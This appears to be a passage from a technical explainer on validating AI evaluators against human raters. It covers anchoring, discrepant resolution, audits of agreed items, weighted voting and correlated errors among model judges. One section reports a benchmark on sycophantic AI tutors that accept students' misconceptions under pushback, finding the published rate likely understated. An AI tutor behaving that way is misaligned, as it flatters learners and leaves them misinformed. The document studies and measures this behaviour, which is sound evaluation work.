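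When both models disagreed with the dataset's label, the adjudicators sided with the models on 71% of the summaries in one dataset and 87% in the other. In the two datasets combined, the adjudicators found a hallucination in 94 of the 101 summaries where at least one model had quoted a suspect phrase, and in 13 of the 40 where neither model had quoted one and only the dataset's label indicated a problem.

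A quoted phrase is easy to check against the article, so the models may have found real errors that the original annotators missed. But adjudicators who see a phrase marked as suspect may also tend to agree that something is wrong with it. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody re-evaluated the same summaries without seeing the models' answers. The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination, so some of the new labels may reflect a stricter standard than the original annotators applied.

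The tie-breaking rule made matters worse. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after a discussion, the final label came from a vote among the adjudicators, the two models and the original dataset. When the adjudicators split, their votes cancel out, so if the two models agree, their answer becomes the label used to score them. This could have affected at most 22 of the 141 summaries, because the adjudicators agreed on the rest from the start. Even so, a rater whose work is in dispute shouldn't get a vote on the outcome. Atasoy and colleagues reported higher accuracy for both models under the new labels, but re-checking only disputed items biases such figures.

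### Anchoring

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how strongly AI suggestions anchor people in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They registered their plan in advance and recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotes about health and vaccines in New York and 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

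Some groups worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, presented as plain suggestions, as suggestions from an AI, or as choices already highlighted on the form:

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the human majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

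F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The last two rows give the result for plain suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its score rose only because people's labels had moved closer to them. A company that asks people to review its AI evaluator's ratings, and then tests the evaluator against the reviewed ratings, would get a similarly inflated score.

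Carelessness doesn't easily explain this. The suggestions didn't make people faster, and people failed simple comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without them, though they felt more confident with them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't help much either, since they still adopted most of them.

The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective and GPT-4 may have applied some labels more sensibly than the crowdworkers did. Specialists can be influenced too, though perhaps less easily than crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

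An adjudicator is in a slightly different position, because they see two conflicting ratings and could be drawn to either one. In practice, though, an AI evaluator usually supplies a fluent paragraph, while a human rater may have left three words or nothing. The invented example shows what this could do. Suppose that a blind adjudicator would side with the AI evaluator on half of each kind of dispute. A second adjudicator reads the AI evaluator's explanations and, as a result, changes sides on half of the 40 items where they would have opposed it:

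| | Blind adjudicator | Adjudicator who reads the AI's explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disputes decided for the AI evaluator | 40 | 60 |
| Disputes decided for the human | 40 | 20 |
| Responses recorded as failures | 80 | 90 |

The AI evaluator goes from a tie with the human rater to a three-to-one win, though neither has changed any ratings. If the explanations pointed to real errors, the second set of labels is better. The team can test this by having a model write the best case for the opposite rating on some items. If adjudicators accept whichever case they read, the writing is swaying them rather than the quality of the response.

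It also helps to have adjudicators record a rating and a reason before they see anything else. *PrivacyAlign*, the study of how AI agents handle private information, did this with its crowdworkers. They first judged whether each of two responses leaked private details or omitted useful ones. They then saw an AI-written summary of the details in each response and could revise their answers. The summary did not label any detail as private or relevant, so it could remind people of details they had overlooked without suggesting a conclusion.

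A team can do the same with disputed ratings. The adjudicator first rates the item blind, then reads both raters' reasons without knowing which came from the AI evaluator, and decides whether to change the rating. By keeping both answers, the team can see how many decisions depended on the reasons. The team should also mix in some items on which the raters agreed. Zhang notes that essays a reader has just scored can influence how they judge the next one, and someone who knows that every item is disputed will probably look harder for faults.

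### Letting another model adjudicate

A model can give a blind rating as easily as a person can, at much lower cost. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tried this on 1,000 proofs written for Olympiad problems. Experts had graded the proofs from 0 to 7, with 6 or higher counting as a pass. Three inexpensive models graded the same proofs, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. This rule conflicted with the expert grade on 121 proofs, passing 45 that the experts had failed and failing 76 that they had passed.

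GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the three, then regraded 40 of the disputed proofs. It had the problem, a correct solution and the candidate proof, but not the earlier grades:

| Dispute | Proofs regraded | GPT-5.5 backed the human | GPT-5.5 backed the models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Models pass, human fails | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Models fail, human passes | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 18 |

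GPT-5.5's verdicts favored the human grade on 55% of the 40 proofs, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 69%. The sample also contained a larger share of the first kind of dispute than the full set did. Weighting the two rows to match all 121 disputes lowers the figure to about 52%. The verdicts therefore gave almost no general reason to prefer one side over the other.

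GPT-5.5's reasons helped to explain the disputes. They usually concerned one technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. An adjudicator can answer that question for one proof, but the organisers could settle it for all of them by adding a line to the rubric.

The grading scale caused many of the other conflicts. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, whereas people could also award partial credit. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. A model that judged such a proof mostly right had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 meant a pass. GPT-5.5 adjudicated without seeing the earlier grades, but this didn't solve the problem because it used the same scale. When it agreed with the human that one of the 45 proofs should fail, it gave the proof 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points away from the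 human grade. Counting such a grade as support for the human is correct about whether the proof passes but misleading about its quality.

A model's agreement with other models also deserves less weight than its agreement with a person, because models often make the same mistakes. By that reasoning, the 22 decisions for the human are somewhat stronger evidence than the 18 for the models.

For questions about social norms, a blind model lacks something important, which is knowledge of what people think. *PrivacyAlign* tested whether showing an AI evaluator the crowdworkers' annotations would help. Four models judged 60 responses, and the researchers compared the results with labels that they had carefully assigned themselves. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa:

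| What the AI evaluator saw | Leaks private details | Omits useful details |
|---|---:|---:|
| No human annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of another response to the same task | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both responses, including the one it was judging | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| For comparison, the crowdworkers' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The third row is closest to adjudication, because the model is given what people said about the disputed item. On leaks, it did no better than the majority label it was given, so the team could have used that label without the model. On omissions, it did better than the majority label. The crowdworkers may have judged omissions poorly because they saw only the two responses, not the agent's full records, and mostly compared the responses with each other. With 60 responses, small differences in kappa don't mean much.

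The second row is better evidence that the model learns from the annotations, since the model couldn't copy a label for the response it was judging. People's comments on another response to the same task show which details they consider private, and the model can apply that to a new case.

The annotations also made the AI evaluators agree more with one another when they judged new responses. Average pairwise kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. Some of this is probably a real improvement, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several annotators the same AI suggestions automatically raises their agreement. The same applies to models that read the same human notes. Once an AI adjudicator has seen the human ratings, its agreement with them is no longer independent.

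More information doesn't help every model. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59 on leaks with no annotations and 0.67 with annotations of the other response, but returned to 0.59 when it also saw annotations of the response it was judging. It may have repeated some crowdworkers' mistakes. A team can check for this by running the adjudicator without the human ratings, then with them, and having a person decide the items where its answer changes.

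## The error of re-checking only the disagreements

After an adjudicator settles the disputed items, a team may want to correct the reference labels and recalculate the AI evaluator's accuracy. Medical statisticians call this discrepant resolution. It almost always produces a higher figure, and would even if the adjudicator decided at random. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) reports that laboratories have used it on new diagnostic tests since at least 1984, and that the first concerns about it appeared only in 1996. Atasoy and colleagues did much the same with their news summaries.

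### Why the figure can only rise

Suppose two raters agree on *A* items and dispute *D*, out of *N* in total. Measured against the human's labels, the AI evaluator is right on *A*/*N* of them. The adjudicator then backs the AI evaluator on a share *s* of the disputes, and the team changes those labels. The AI evaluator's apparent accuracy becomes

(*A* + *sD*) / *N*.

This can't be lower than *A*/*N*. Re-checking can turn a disputed item into an agreement, but it can't reveal that an agreement was a shared mistake, because nobody looks at the agreed items again.

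In the invented example, the AI evaluator and the human agree on 920 responses and disagree on 80. An adjudicator who settles the disagreements by tossing a coin will side with each of them about 40 times, which raises the apparent accuracy of both from 92% to 96%. The FDA makes this point about coin flips in its guidance on diagnostic tests, where it calls discrepant resolution "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference.

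The guidance works through an example with 220 people. Each takes a new test and an older, imperfect one, and a third test that is always right settles the nine disputes. The last column gives the truth for everyone, which the researchers in this situation would know only for the two middle rows:

| New test | Older test | People | People who have the condition |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
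| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. The third test matches the new one in eight of the nine disagreements, so agreement rises to 219 people, an apparent 99.5%. On the corrected figures, the new test seems to have detected 45 of the 46 people with the condition.

In fact, 51 people had the condition, and the new test found 44 of them, or 86%. Both tests missed the same six people who had it and wrongly flagged the same person who didn't. Re-checking only the disagreements misses these seven mistakes, even when the third test never errs, as in this example. The new test was right about 212 people, or 96.4%, so the original 95.9% was closer to its true accuracy than the corrected figure.

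Settling the disputes with a third test shows which of the two original tests is right more often. The FDA accepts that conclusion if the third test is trustworthy, but it doesn't accept an estimate of how much more accurate the better test is.

### The same effect in real data

Alonzo and Pepe recalculated the results of a chlamydia study of 324 people at clinics in China and Taiwan. The study used a new antigen test, a cell culture and a DNA test. Measured against the culture alone, the antigen test caught 20 of 23 infections, or 87.0%. Using the DNA test to settle the ten cases where the two tests disagreed raised the figure to 24 of 26, or 92.3%.

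They then counted a person as infected if either the culture or the DNA test was positive, whatever the antigen test had found. This meant using DNA results for the 294 people who had tested negative on both the culture and the antigen test, two of whom were DNA-positive. The antigen test's catch rate fell to 24 of 29, or 82.8%. The new definition had added three infections, those two and one person with a positive culture but a negative DNA test. Adding only the first two would have given a rate of 24 of 28, or about 86%.

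Two people out of 294 matter because the whole study had fewer than 30 infections. Alonzo and Pepe calculate that if nine of the 294 had been positive, the catch rate would have been 66.7%. The same problem arises when an AI evaluator looks for rare failures, because even a small error rate among thousands of agreed passes can mean more missed failures than found ones.

Discrepant resolution does have a defence. In *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) compared it mathematically with other ways of coping with an imperfect reference. In one setting, 10% of people have the condition, the new test detects 90% of them, and the two other tests detect only 60% each. By their formulas, the new test's estimated detection rate would be about 56% when one of the weaker tests is the reference and about 94% after discrepant resolution,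 which is much closer to the true 90%.

That calculation assumes that the three tests err independently. When the new test and the first reference tended to err on the same people, discrepant resolution was best only in some cases. Subtil and colleagues also point out that it usually overestimates the new test's accuracy, which they consider more serious in medicine than underestimating it. Overestimation is also the more serious error for an AI evaluator meant to catch dangerous outputs, because a team that overrates the evaluator will check less of its work.

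The practice continues in medicine despite the criticism. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that positive percent agreement improved to 95.3% after researchers retested 62 disputed results, 34 of which remained unresolved.

### Auditing the agreed items

The repair is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreed items along with the disputed ones. The team sorts the items into the four groups of the original table, checks some or all of each group, and scales up what it finds:

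estimated failures = sum over the groups of (items in the group × share of checked items that fail).

Suppose the team with the invented chatbot has an adjudicator check all 120 responses that at least one rater failed, plus a random 88 of the 880 that both passed:

| Group | Responses | Checked | Confirmed failures | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both fail | 40 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
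| Only the AI evaluator fails | 60 | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Only the human fails | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Both pass | 880 | 88 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 208 | 92 | 128 |

The sample covers a tenth of the joint passes, so each failure in it stands for ten. A team that had checked only the 80 disputes would have assumed that all 40 joint failures were real and that none of the 880 joint passes was bad. The two approaches give very different results:

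| | Disputes checked only | Agreed items audited too |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures among the 1,000 responses | 90 | 128 |
| Share of failures the AI evaluator caught | 83% | 57% |
| Share of failures the human caught | 61% | 41% |
| Share of the AI evaluator's fails that were right | 75% | 73% |
| Share of the human's fails that were right | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy of each rater | 96% | 92% |

The careful adjudicator sided with each rater on 40 of the 80 disputes, so checking only the disputes raised both raters' scores to 96%, just as the coin did. The raters really are equally accurate, but the AI evaluator catches more failures and raises more false alarms than the human rater.

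Some comparisons hardly depend on the audit. The AI evaluator caught 73 confirmed failures and the human caught 53, and that ratio stays the same however many failures both missed. The share of "fail" ratings that were right doesn't depend on the joint passes either, so Alonzo and Pepe allow discrepant resolution when the only goal is to estimate how often a positive result is correct. A team that wants to know how many failures were missed still needs the audit.

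### What a small sample leaves uncertain

Four failures in a sample of 88 give only a rough estimate of the failure rate among the joint passes. A standard 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 11.1%, or 16 to 98 hidden failures among the 880. That puts the total number of failures between 104 and 186, so the AI evaluator caught between 39% and 70% of them and the human between 28% and 51%. Even the upper ends are below the 83% and 61% that the team would have reported from the disputes alone.

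Even if none of the 88 sampled responses had failed, the result would still be consistent with as many as 37 hidden failures and a catch rate as low as 58% for the AI evaluator.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the joint passes, so any extra checks should go there. To halve the width of the interval, the team would need to check about four times as many joint passes, but it usually doesn't have to check them all. In the chlamydia data, Alonzo and Pepe calculate that retesting half of the agreed negatives would have made the standard error of the catch rate only 15% larger than retesting every one.

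Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out standard errors for this kind of audit. Their invented example has 3,000 specimens, with 1,800 positive on both tests, 400 negative on both, and 800 in dispute. They use a perfect test to check 200 specimens from each of four groups (both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement), or 800 in total. The new test's catch rate comes out at 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 90% when measured against the imperfect reference. They calculate that checking specimens at random, ignoring the original results, would take about 1,450 checks to reach the same precision. Grouping by the original results reduces the number of checks because those results are informative, even though neither test is reliable.

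The sample has to be random within each group, not a set of items a reviewer picked because they looked suspicious. Agreed items that a team mixes in with the disputes can also serve as the audit if the team drew them at random and recorded how many it drew from each group.

Latent class models can use the ratings alone to estimate how many failures both raters missed, but they have to assume how far the raters' mistakes overlap. In the example, the AI evaluator and the human both caught 38 failures, one of them caught another 35 alone, and the other caught another 15 alone. If they had missed failures independently, these counts would imply that both missed about 14 (35 × 15 / 38), but the audit suggests that both missed 40.

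### An audit of AI tutors

EduFrameTrap, a benchmark introduced in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), includes an audit of this kind, and the audit changes how the main result should be read. The benchmark tests whether an AI tutor keeps correcting a student who pushes back. The student states a common misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then insists, for instance by claiming that their notes contradict the tutor or by pleading not to be made to feel stupid. The tutor counts as sycophantic if it then accepts the misconception or makes its correction less clear.

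GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both the tutors and the AI evaluators. The evaluators disagreed on 530 of the 4,529 usable responses. The authors reviewed all 530 and ruled 520 sycophantic and 10 acceptable. GPT-5.2 was a much more lenient evaluator than Claude, flagging 120 responses as sycophantic, none of them its own, while Claude flagged 634.

Kasneci and Kasneci also drew 100 random cases on which the evaluators had agreed. Two were unusable. The authors changed the verdict on 10 of the other 98 (10.2%) from acceptable to sycophantic.

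The benchmark's published sycophancy rate is 14.1%. That figure includes the 10 overturned cases, but every agreed case outside the sample keeps the evaluators' label. About 3,890 responses had passed both evaluators. If the rate in the audit holds for all of them, roughly 400 were sycophantic, and the overall rate is about 23%. With only 98 cases, the 95% range is about 19% to 29%, which is still entirely above the published rate.

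The audit also lowers the estimate of how many sycophantic responses Claude caught. If all the agreed labels were right, Claude would have caught nearly all of them. But the audit suggests there were about 1,030, and Claude flagged 634 responses, so it caught at most about 62%.

The paper warns that disagreement between the evaluators is only a lower bound on the uncertainty in the labels, and that the rates should be read together with the audit. But it doesn't adjust the headline rate for the audit's findings, so a reader who remembers only "one in seven" will probably underestimate how often these tutors gave in, at least by the authors' own standard.

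That standard is open to question, because the authors adjudicated the labels themselves, by discussion. A warm reply that concedes part of the student's point is hard to classify, and other teachers might have passed some of the 10 cases. They might have passed some of the 520 too, in which case the published rate would also be too high.

### When the adjudicator is wrong

An audit of agreed items no longer assumes that both raters were right, but it does assume that the adjudicator is. For an unbiased estimate, FDA guidance therefore requires a study to check at least some of the agreed cases against a reference standard, meaning the best available method for determining whether a patient has the condition. The FDA warns that results from a lesser test provide little or no information about the new test's accuracy. Repeating either of the original tests doesn't help.

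Small mistakes by the adjudicator matter most among the joint passes, because the team multiplies the number of failures found there to estimate the total. If the adjudicator in the invented example caught every bad response but also failed 2% of good ones, about 17 of the estimated 40 hidden failures would be false alarms.

The opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, happens when an adjudicator shares the raters' blind spots and passes the same bad responses they did. If the adjudicator recognises only half of the failures that both raters missed, the true number of those failures is about 80, not 40, and the AI evaluator caught 43% of all failures, not 57%. Alonzo and Pepe were particularly concerned about third tests whose errors resemble those of the new test. In AI evaluation, a second language model that audits the first is such a test.

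A specialist who traces each claim to its source can come close to a reference standard for factual errors. The FDA also suggests that an expert panel can construct a standard where none exists, ideally before data collection and always independently of the new test's results. For AI outputs, that would mean writing down which evidence decides a case before seeing the AI evaluator's rating. If an item has no single correct rating, it has no such standard. The audit can then estimate only how often the adjudicator would have disagreed with both raters, and it would be wrong to call those disagreements hidden failures.

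If the team can't find a trustworthy adjudicator, it can still report a third opinion without changing any labels. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes retesting 86 disputed results with a third test, which agreed with the new system 55 times and the established one 31 times. The paper reports those counts but reclassifies nothing, because the third test had limitations of its own and was used only on the disputed results.

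## Weighting raters whose accuracy is unknown

Adjudication costs money, so many teams combine the ratings they already have into one label. They usually do this by majority vote, which counts every rater's label equally. This works well when the raters are about equally accurate, but an AI evaluator may be much more or less accurate than the human raters. Suppose an AI evaluator labels 85% of responses correctly, two people each label 70% correctly, and all three err independently, meaning that among responses with the same correct label, one rater's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. The majority is then right 84.7% of the time, slightly less often than the AI evaluator alone.

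### From accuracy to weight

Take a pass-or-fail question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. A rater with accuracy *p* fails a bad response with probability *p* and a good one with probability 1 − *p*. A "fail" from this rater therefore multiplies the odds that the response is bad by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a "pass" divides the odds by the same amount. If the raters are independent, the team can multiply these factors together, or take logarithms and add them. Each rater's vote then has the weight

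*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and the label with the larger total wins. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of 0. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, point out that no rule does better than this weighted vote when the raters really are independent and the weights are accurate.

The AI evaluator in the example has a weight of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and each person has a weight of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. Two people who disagree with the AI evaluator have a combined weight of 1.69 and lose, while three have 2.54 and win. The margin also shows how confident the team should be. The AI evaluator's answer has a 51% chance of being right when two people disagree with it and a 31% chance when three do. The weighted vote is right 87.9% of the time with three people on the panel, compared with 85% for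 the AI evaluator alone. Three is the smallest number of people that improves on the AI evaluator's accuracy.

Real ratings need two corrections, the first for how common failures are. If only 10% of responses are bad, the total starts at ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20, instead of 0. A "fail" from this AI evaluator alone then means a 39% chance that the response is bad, which rises to 60% if a person agrees.

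The second correction is for raters who make one kind of mistake more often than the other. An AI evaluator that fails 80% of bad responses and passes 95% of good ones provides stronger evidence when it fails a response than when it passes one. A "fail" adds ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, to the log-odds that the response is bad, and a "pass" adds ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, and an equal average of two scores, which ETS appears to use for essays, doesn't account for it.

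These weights give the most probable label, which isn't always the safest one. A team that worries more about missed failures than false alarms can require a larger weighted total to pass a response, or let a minority of raters veto a pass.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The weights depend on accuracies that nobody has measured. If there are at least three independent raters, however, the team can work out their accuracies from how often they agree. Two raters with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *a* satisfies

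2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

In the example, the AI evaluator agrees with each person on 64% of responses, and the two people agree with each other on 58%. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.28 for each AI–human pair and 0.16 for the human pair. Multiplying the two AI–human values and dividing by the human-pair value cancels the people's accuracies and leaves (2*p* − 1)² = 0.49 for the AI evaluator, so its accuracy is 85%. The same calculation gives 70% for each person, again without an answer key. Accurate raters agree with each other because they are usually right, so a rater who agrees more with the others is probably more accurate.

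The square root of 0.49 could also be −0.7, which would make the AI evaluator right 15% of the time and the human raters right 30% of the time. These accuracies would produce the same agreement rates, so the team has to assume that its raters are mostly better than chance.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, which they had developed for doctors' records. It handles any number of raters and labels, and it estimates each rater's error rates separately for each correct label. It alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the accuracies:

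1. Label every response by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as if those labels were correct.
3. Use the accuracies as weights to calculate the probability of each label for each response.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each response partly towards each label in proportion to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The table applies a simplified version to 100 responses from the same three raters. It gives each rater one accuracy and treats passes and fails as equally common:

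| | Responses | Majority vote | After one round | Final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Probability that the majority is right* | | | | |
| All three agree | 43 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Both people disagree with the AI evaluator | 15 | 100% | 71% | 49% |
| The first person disagrees with the other two | 21 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| The second person disagrees with the other two | 21 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
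| *Estimated accuracy* | | | | |
| AI evaluator | | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Each person | | 79% | 74% | 70% |

At first, each person seems to be right 79% of the time, because each one matches the majority on 79 of the 100 responses. This estimate is too high, because each person's own rating counts toward the majority. In the next round, the odds that the two people are right against the AI evaluator are (0.79/0.21)² × (0.15/0.85), or about 2.5 to 1, which gives the 71%. The people then get only partial credit for those 15 responses, so their estimated accuracy falls, and so does their weight in the following round. After several dozen rounds, the estimates settle at 85% for the AI evaluator and 70% for each person, the accuracies used to generate the table.

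### Counting the unknowns

A method like this can work only if the ratings provide at least as many independent numbers as it has to estimate. On a pass-or-fail question, each rater has two unknown rates: the share of bad responses they fail and the share of good ones they pass. The share of responses that are bad is also unknown for each batch. Two raters can produce four patterns of ratings, and because the shares of a batch with each pattern add up to 100%, only three of those shares are independent.

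| Design | Unknowns | Numbers supplied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two raters, one batch | 5 | 3 |
| Three raters, one batch | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one batch | 9 | 15 |
| Two raters, two batches | 6 | 6 |

Two raters on one batch are therefore not enough, even if they are independent. Both of these accounts fit the invented example, where both raters failed 40 of the 1,000 responses, the AI evaluator alone 60 and the human alone 20:

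| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responses that are truly bad | 50 | 100 |
| Bad responses the AI evaluator fails | 95.5% | 82% |
| Good responses the AI evaluator fails | 5.5% | 2% |
| Bad responses the human fails | 81.6% | 48.5% |
| Good responses the human fails | 2.0% | 1.3% |

In 1980 the statisticians S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed how a second population can solve this problem for medical tests. Their method assumes that the two tests have the same error rates in both populations and that the condition is more common in one of them. The second population adds three independent observed frequencies but only one unknown, which is how common the condition is there.

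For the chatbot, the team could have the same two raters judge another 1,000 responses to harder prompts. Suppose the AI evaluator fails 420 of them. The human should then fail about 343 under account A, but only about 249 under account B, where the human misses half of the bad responses. The team can tell which account fits by comparing the human's actual count with these two predictions.

This works only if the two batches have clearly different failure rates. If the rates are the same, the second batch repeats the information in the first. Each rater also has to catch the same share of bad responses in both batches. That is doubtful if one batch has harder prompts, because its failures may be subtler as well as more common.

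Three raters on one batch supply exactly as many numbers as there are unknowns. This doesn't contradict the proof by Chen and colleagues that a panel's ratings are compatible with any failure rate, because the assumption of independence rules out their extreme case, in which the ratings have nothing to do with quality and yet tend to agree. Independent raters who ignored quality would agree only as often as chance predicts. But three raters leave no spare numbers for testing the assumption, so the model will often fit the data perfectly even if the raters aren't independent. Four raters leave six spare numbers, which can reveal some kinds of dependence.

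Longer scales make matters worse. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, asked when an AI evaluator's scores are enough to rank several models correctly, if the evaluator makes the same kinds of mistake on all of them. With two possible scores, one such evaluator is enough to find the true order, though not the true scores, as long as it is more likely to give the low score to bad answers than to good ones. With three or more scores, they prove that the true order can remain unknown even with unlimited data. An invented case with scores from 1 to 3 shows why:

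| | Share scored 1, 2 and 3 | Average if the evaluator is accurate | Average if it scores a quarter of the true 2s as 1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot A | 40%, 15%, 45% | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| Chatbot B | 20%, 60%, 20% | 2.00 | 2.20 |

The evaluator treats both chatbots alike, but its harshness towards middling answers hurts chatbot B more, because B gives more of them. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the evaluator is harsh in this way. Vossler and colleagues recommend expressing assumptions about such bias as probabilities and repeating the analysis with different ones. In some of their tests, the resulting uncertainty ranges contained the true answer 30% more often than those from existing methods, which account only for sampling error.

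### When raters make the same mistakes

The weights so far assume independent raters. AI evaluators usually aren't independent, because many of them were trained on similar data and are given the same prompt. Three independent AI evaluators with 85% accuracy have a combined weight of 5.20, so it takes seven people with 70% accuracy to outvote them. If the three are copies of one model, their combined weight should be only 1.73, the weight of a single evaluator, and three such people should be enough to outvote them.

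It also corrupts the accuracy estimates. Suppose that two similar AI evaluators and one person rate 100 responses. All three agree on 72, the person disagrees with both AI evaluators on 24, and each AI evaluator is alone on 2. The AI evaluators agree with each other on 96% of responses and with the person on only 74%. Applying the formula for three independent raters gives the middle column of this table. The right-hand column is another account that fits the same counts:

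| | The raters are independent | The AI evaluators share mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of each AI evaluator | 98% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the person | 75% | 90% |
| How often the person is right when alone | 0.1% | 68% |

In the right-hand account, both AI evaluators are right on 78% of responses and both are wrong on 18%. The person is the best rater of the three, but the formula ranks them last and gives almost no weight to their 24 dissents. Majority vote would also favor the AI evaluators' answers, but it wouldn't report 99.9% confidence.

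In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of accuracy, and that their assumptions are often hard to verify. It recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions. Subtil and colleagues cite research that found this problem with models that differed only in how they allowed the tests' errors to depend on each other.

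We can't tell from the ratings in this example which account is right, but we can find out by having a specialist check ten of the 24 responses. The person should be right on almost none of the ten if the first account is correct, and on about seven if the second is.

### Three AI evaluators are not three votes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows how strong the dependence can be. It compared AI evaluators of different designs on 5,003 rubric judgements that people had also made. Jev, a commercial "decision model", returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are ordinary language models that can reason before answering. The researchers expected these designs to produce different mistakes.

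They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models had answered the same items. Of the 252 answers, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. They estimated that independent errors would match only 50.3% of the time, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. They needed this baseline because two models that always score low would often give the same wrong answer even if they had nothing more specific in common.

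Taking the median of the three models' scores would not have fixed this, since the median repeated the error on at least 79 of the 84 items. The median differs from Jev's answer only if at least two of the three scores do. Only ten of the 252 answers differed from Jev's, so this could have happened on at most five items. Across the whole study, a median jury was never significantly more accurate than the best single evaluator on the panel.

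Replacing the three models with more expensive ones from the same companies didn't help either. 94.8% of answers still repeated Jev's confident errors. When the researchers asked the original models to reason harder, the figure was 97.2%. The dependence was somewhat weaker with a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if they were independent.

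Here, "error" means only a departure from the human label. In the six of seven datasets that had several human raters per item, the raters had disagreed among themselves about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so many of these items may have had more than one reasonable rating. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the AI evaluators' rubric didn't mention. The authors suspect this because Jev and the three language models tended to score lower than people did, and they suggest testing it by giving the same rubric to untrained human readers. Either explanation would make the AI evaluators less wrong than they appear, but their agreement would still reflect a common reading of the rubric and couldn't count as three independent checks on it.

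Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a study of more than 350 models which found that errors are highly correlated even between models from different companies, especially among larger and more accurate ones. Choosing evaluators from three different companies is sensible, but a team should still measure how independent the evaluators' errors are.

### Including the dependence in the model

Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate how strongly each pair of AI evaluators tends to vote together, instead of assuming that evaluators vote independently. They use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence each other. In the simpler version, the strength of each pair's tendency to vote together is the same for good and bad responses. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, but the estimated weights account for redundant agreement.

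The fuller version allows the dependence between evaluators to differ between good and bad responses, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence of quality. For example, AI evaluators might judge good responses more or less independently, while something about a bad response leads them all to the same verdict, usually "fail" but sometimes "pass". A nearly unanimous "pass" would then be a sign of a bad response, but a weighted vote would count it as overwhelming evidence of a good one. The paper proves that in a case like this, a rule that assumes independence keeps misjudging a fixed share of the bad responses however many evaluators the team adds, even though each evaluator is better than chance, while a rule that uses the dependence gets arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy.

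The researchers tested these methods with six AI evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The methods estimated everything from the evaluators' votes alone, and existing labels served only to score the results:

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes | Dependence included, fuller version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
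| Is a news summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

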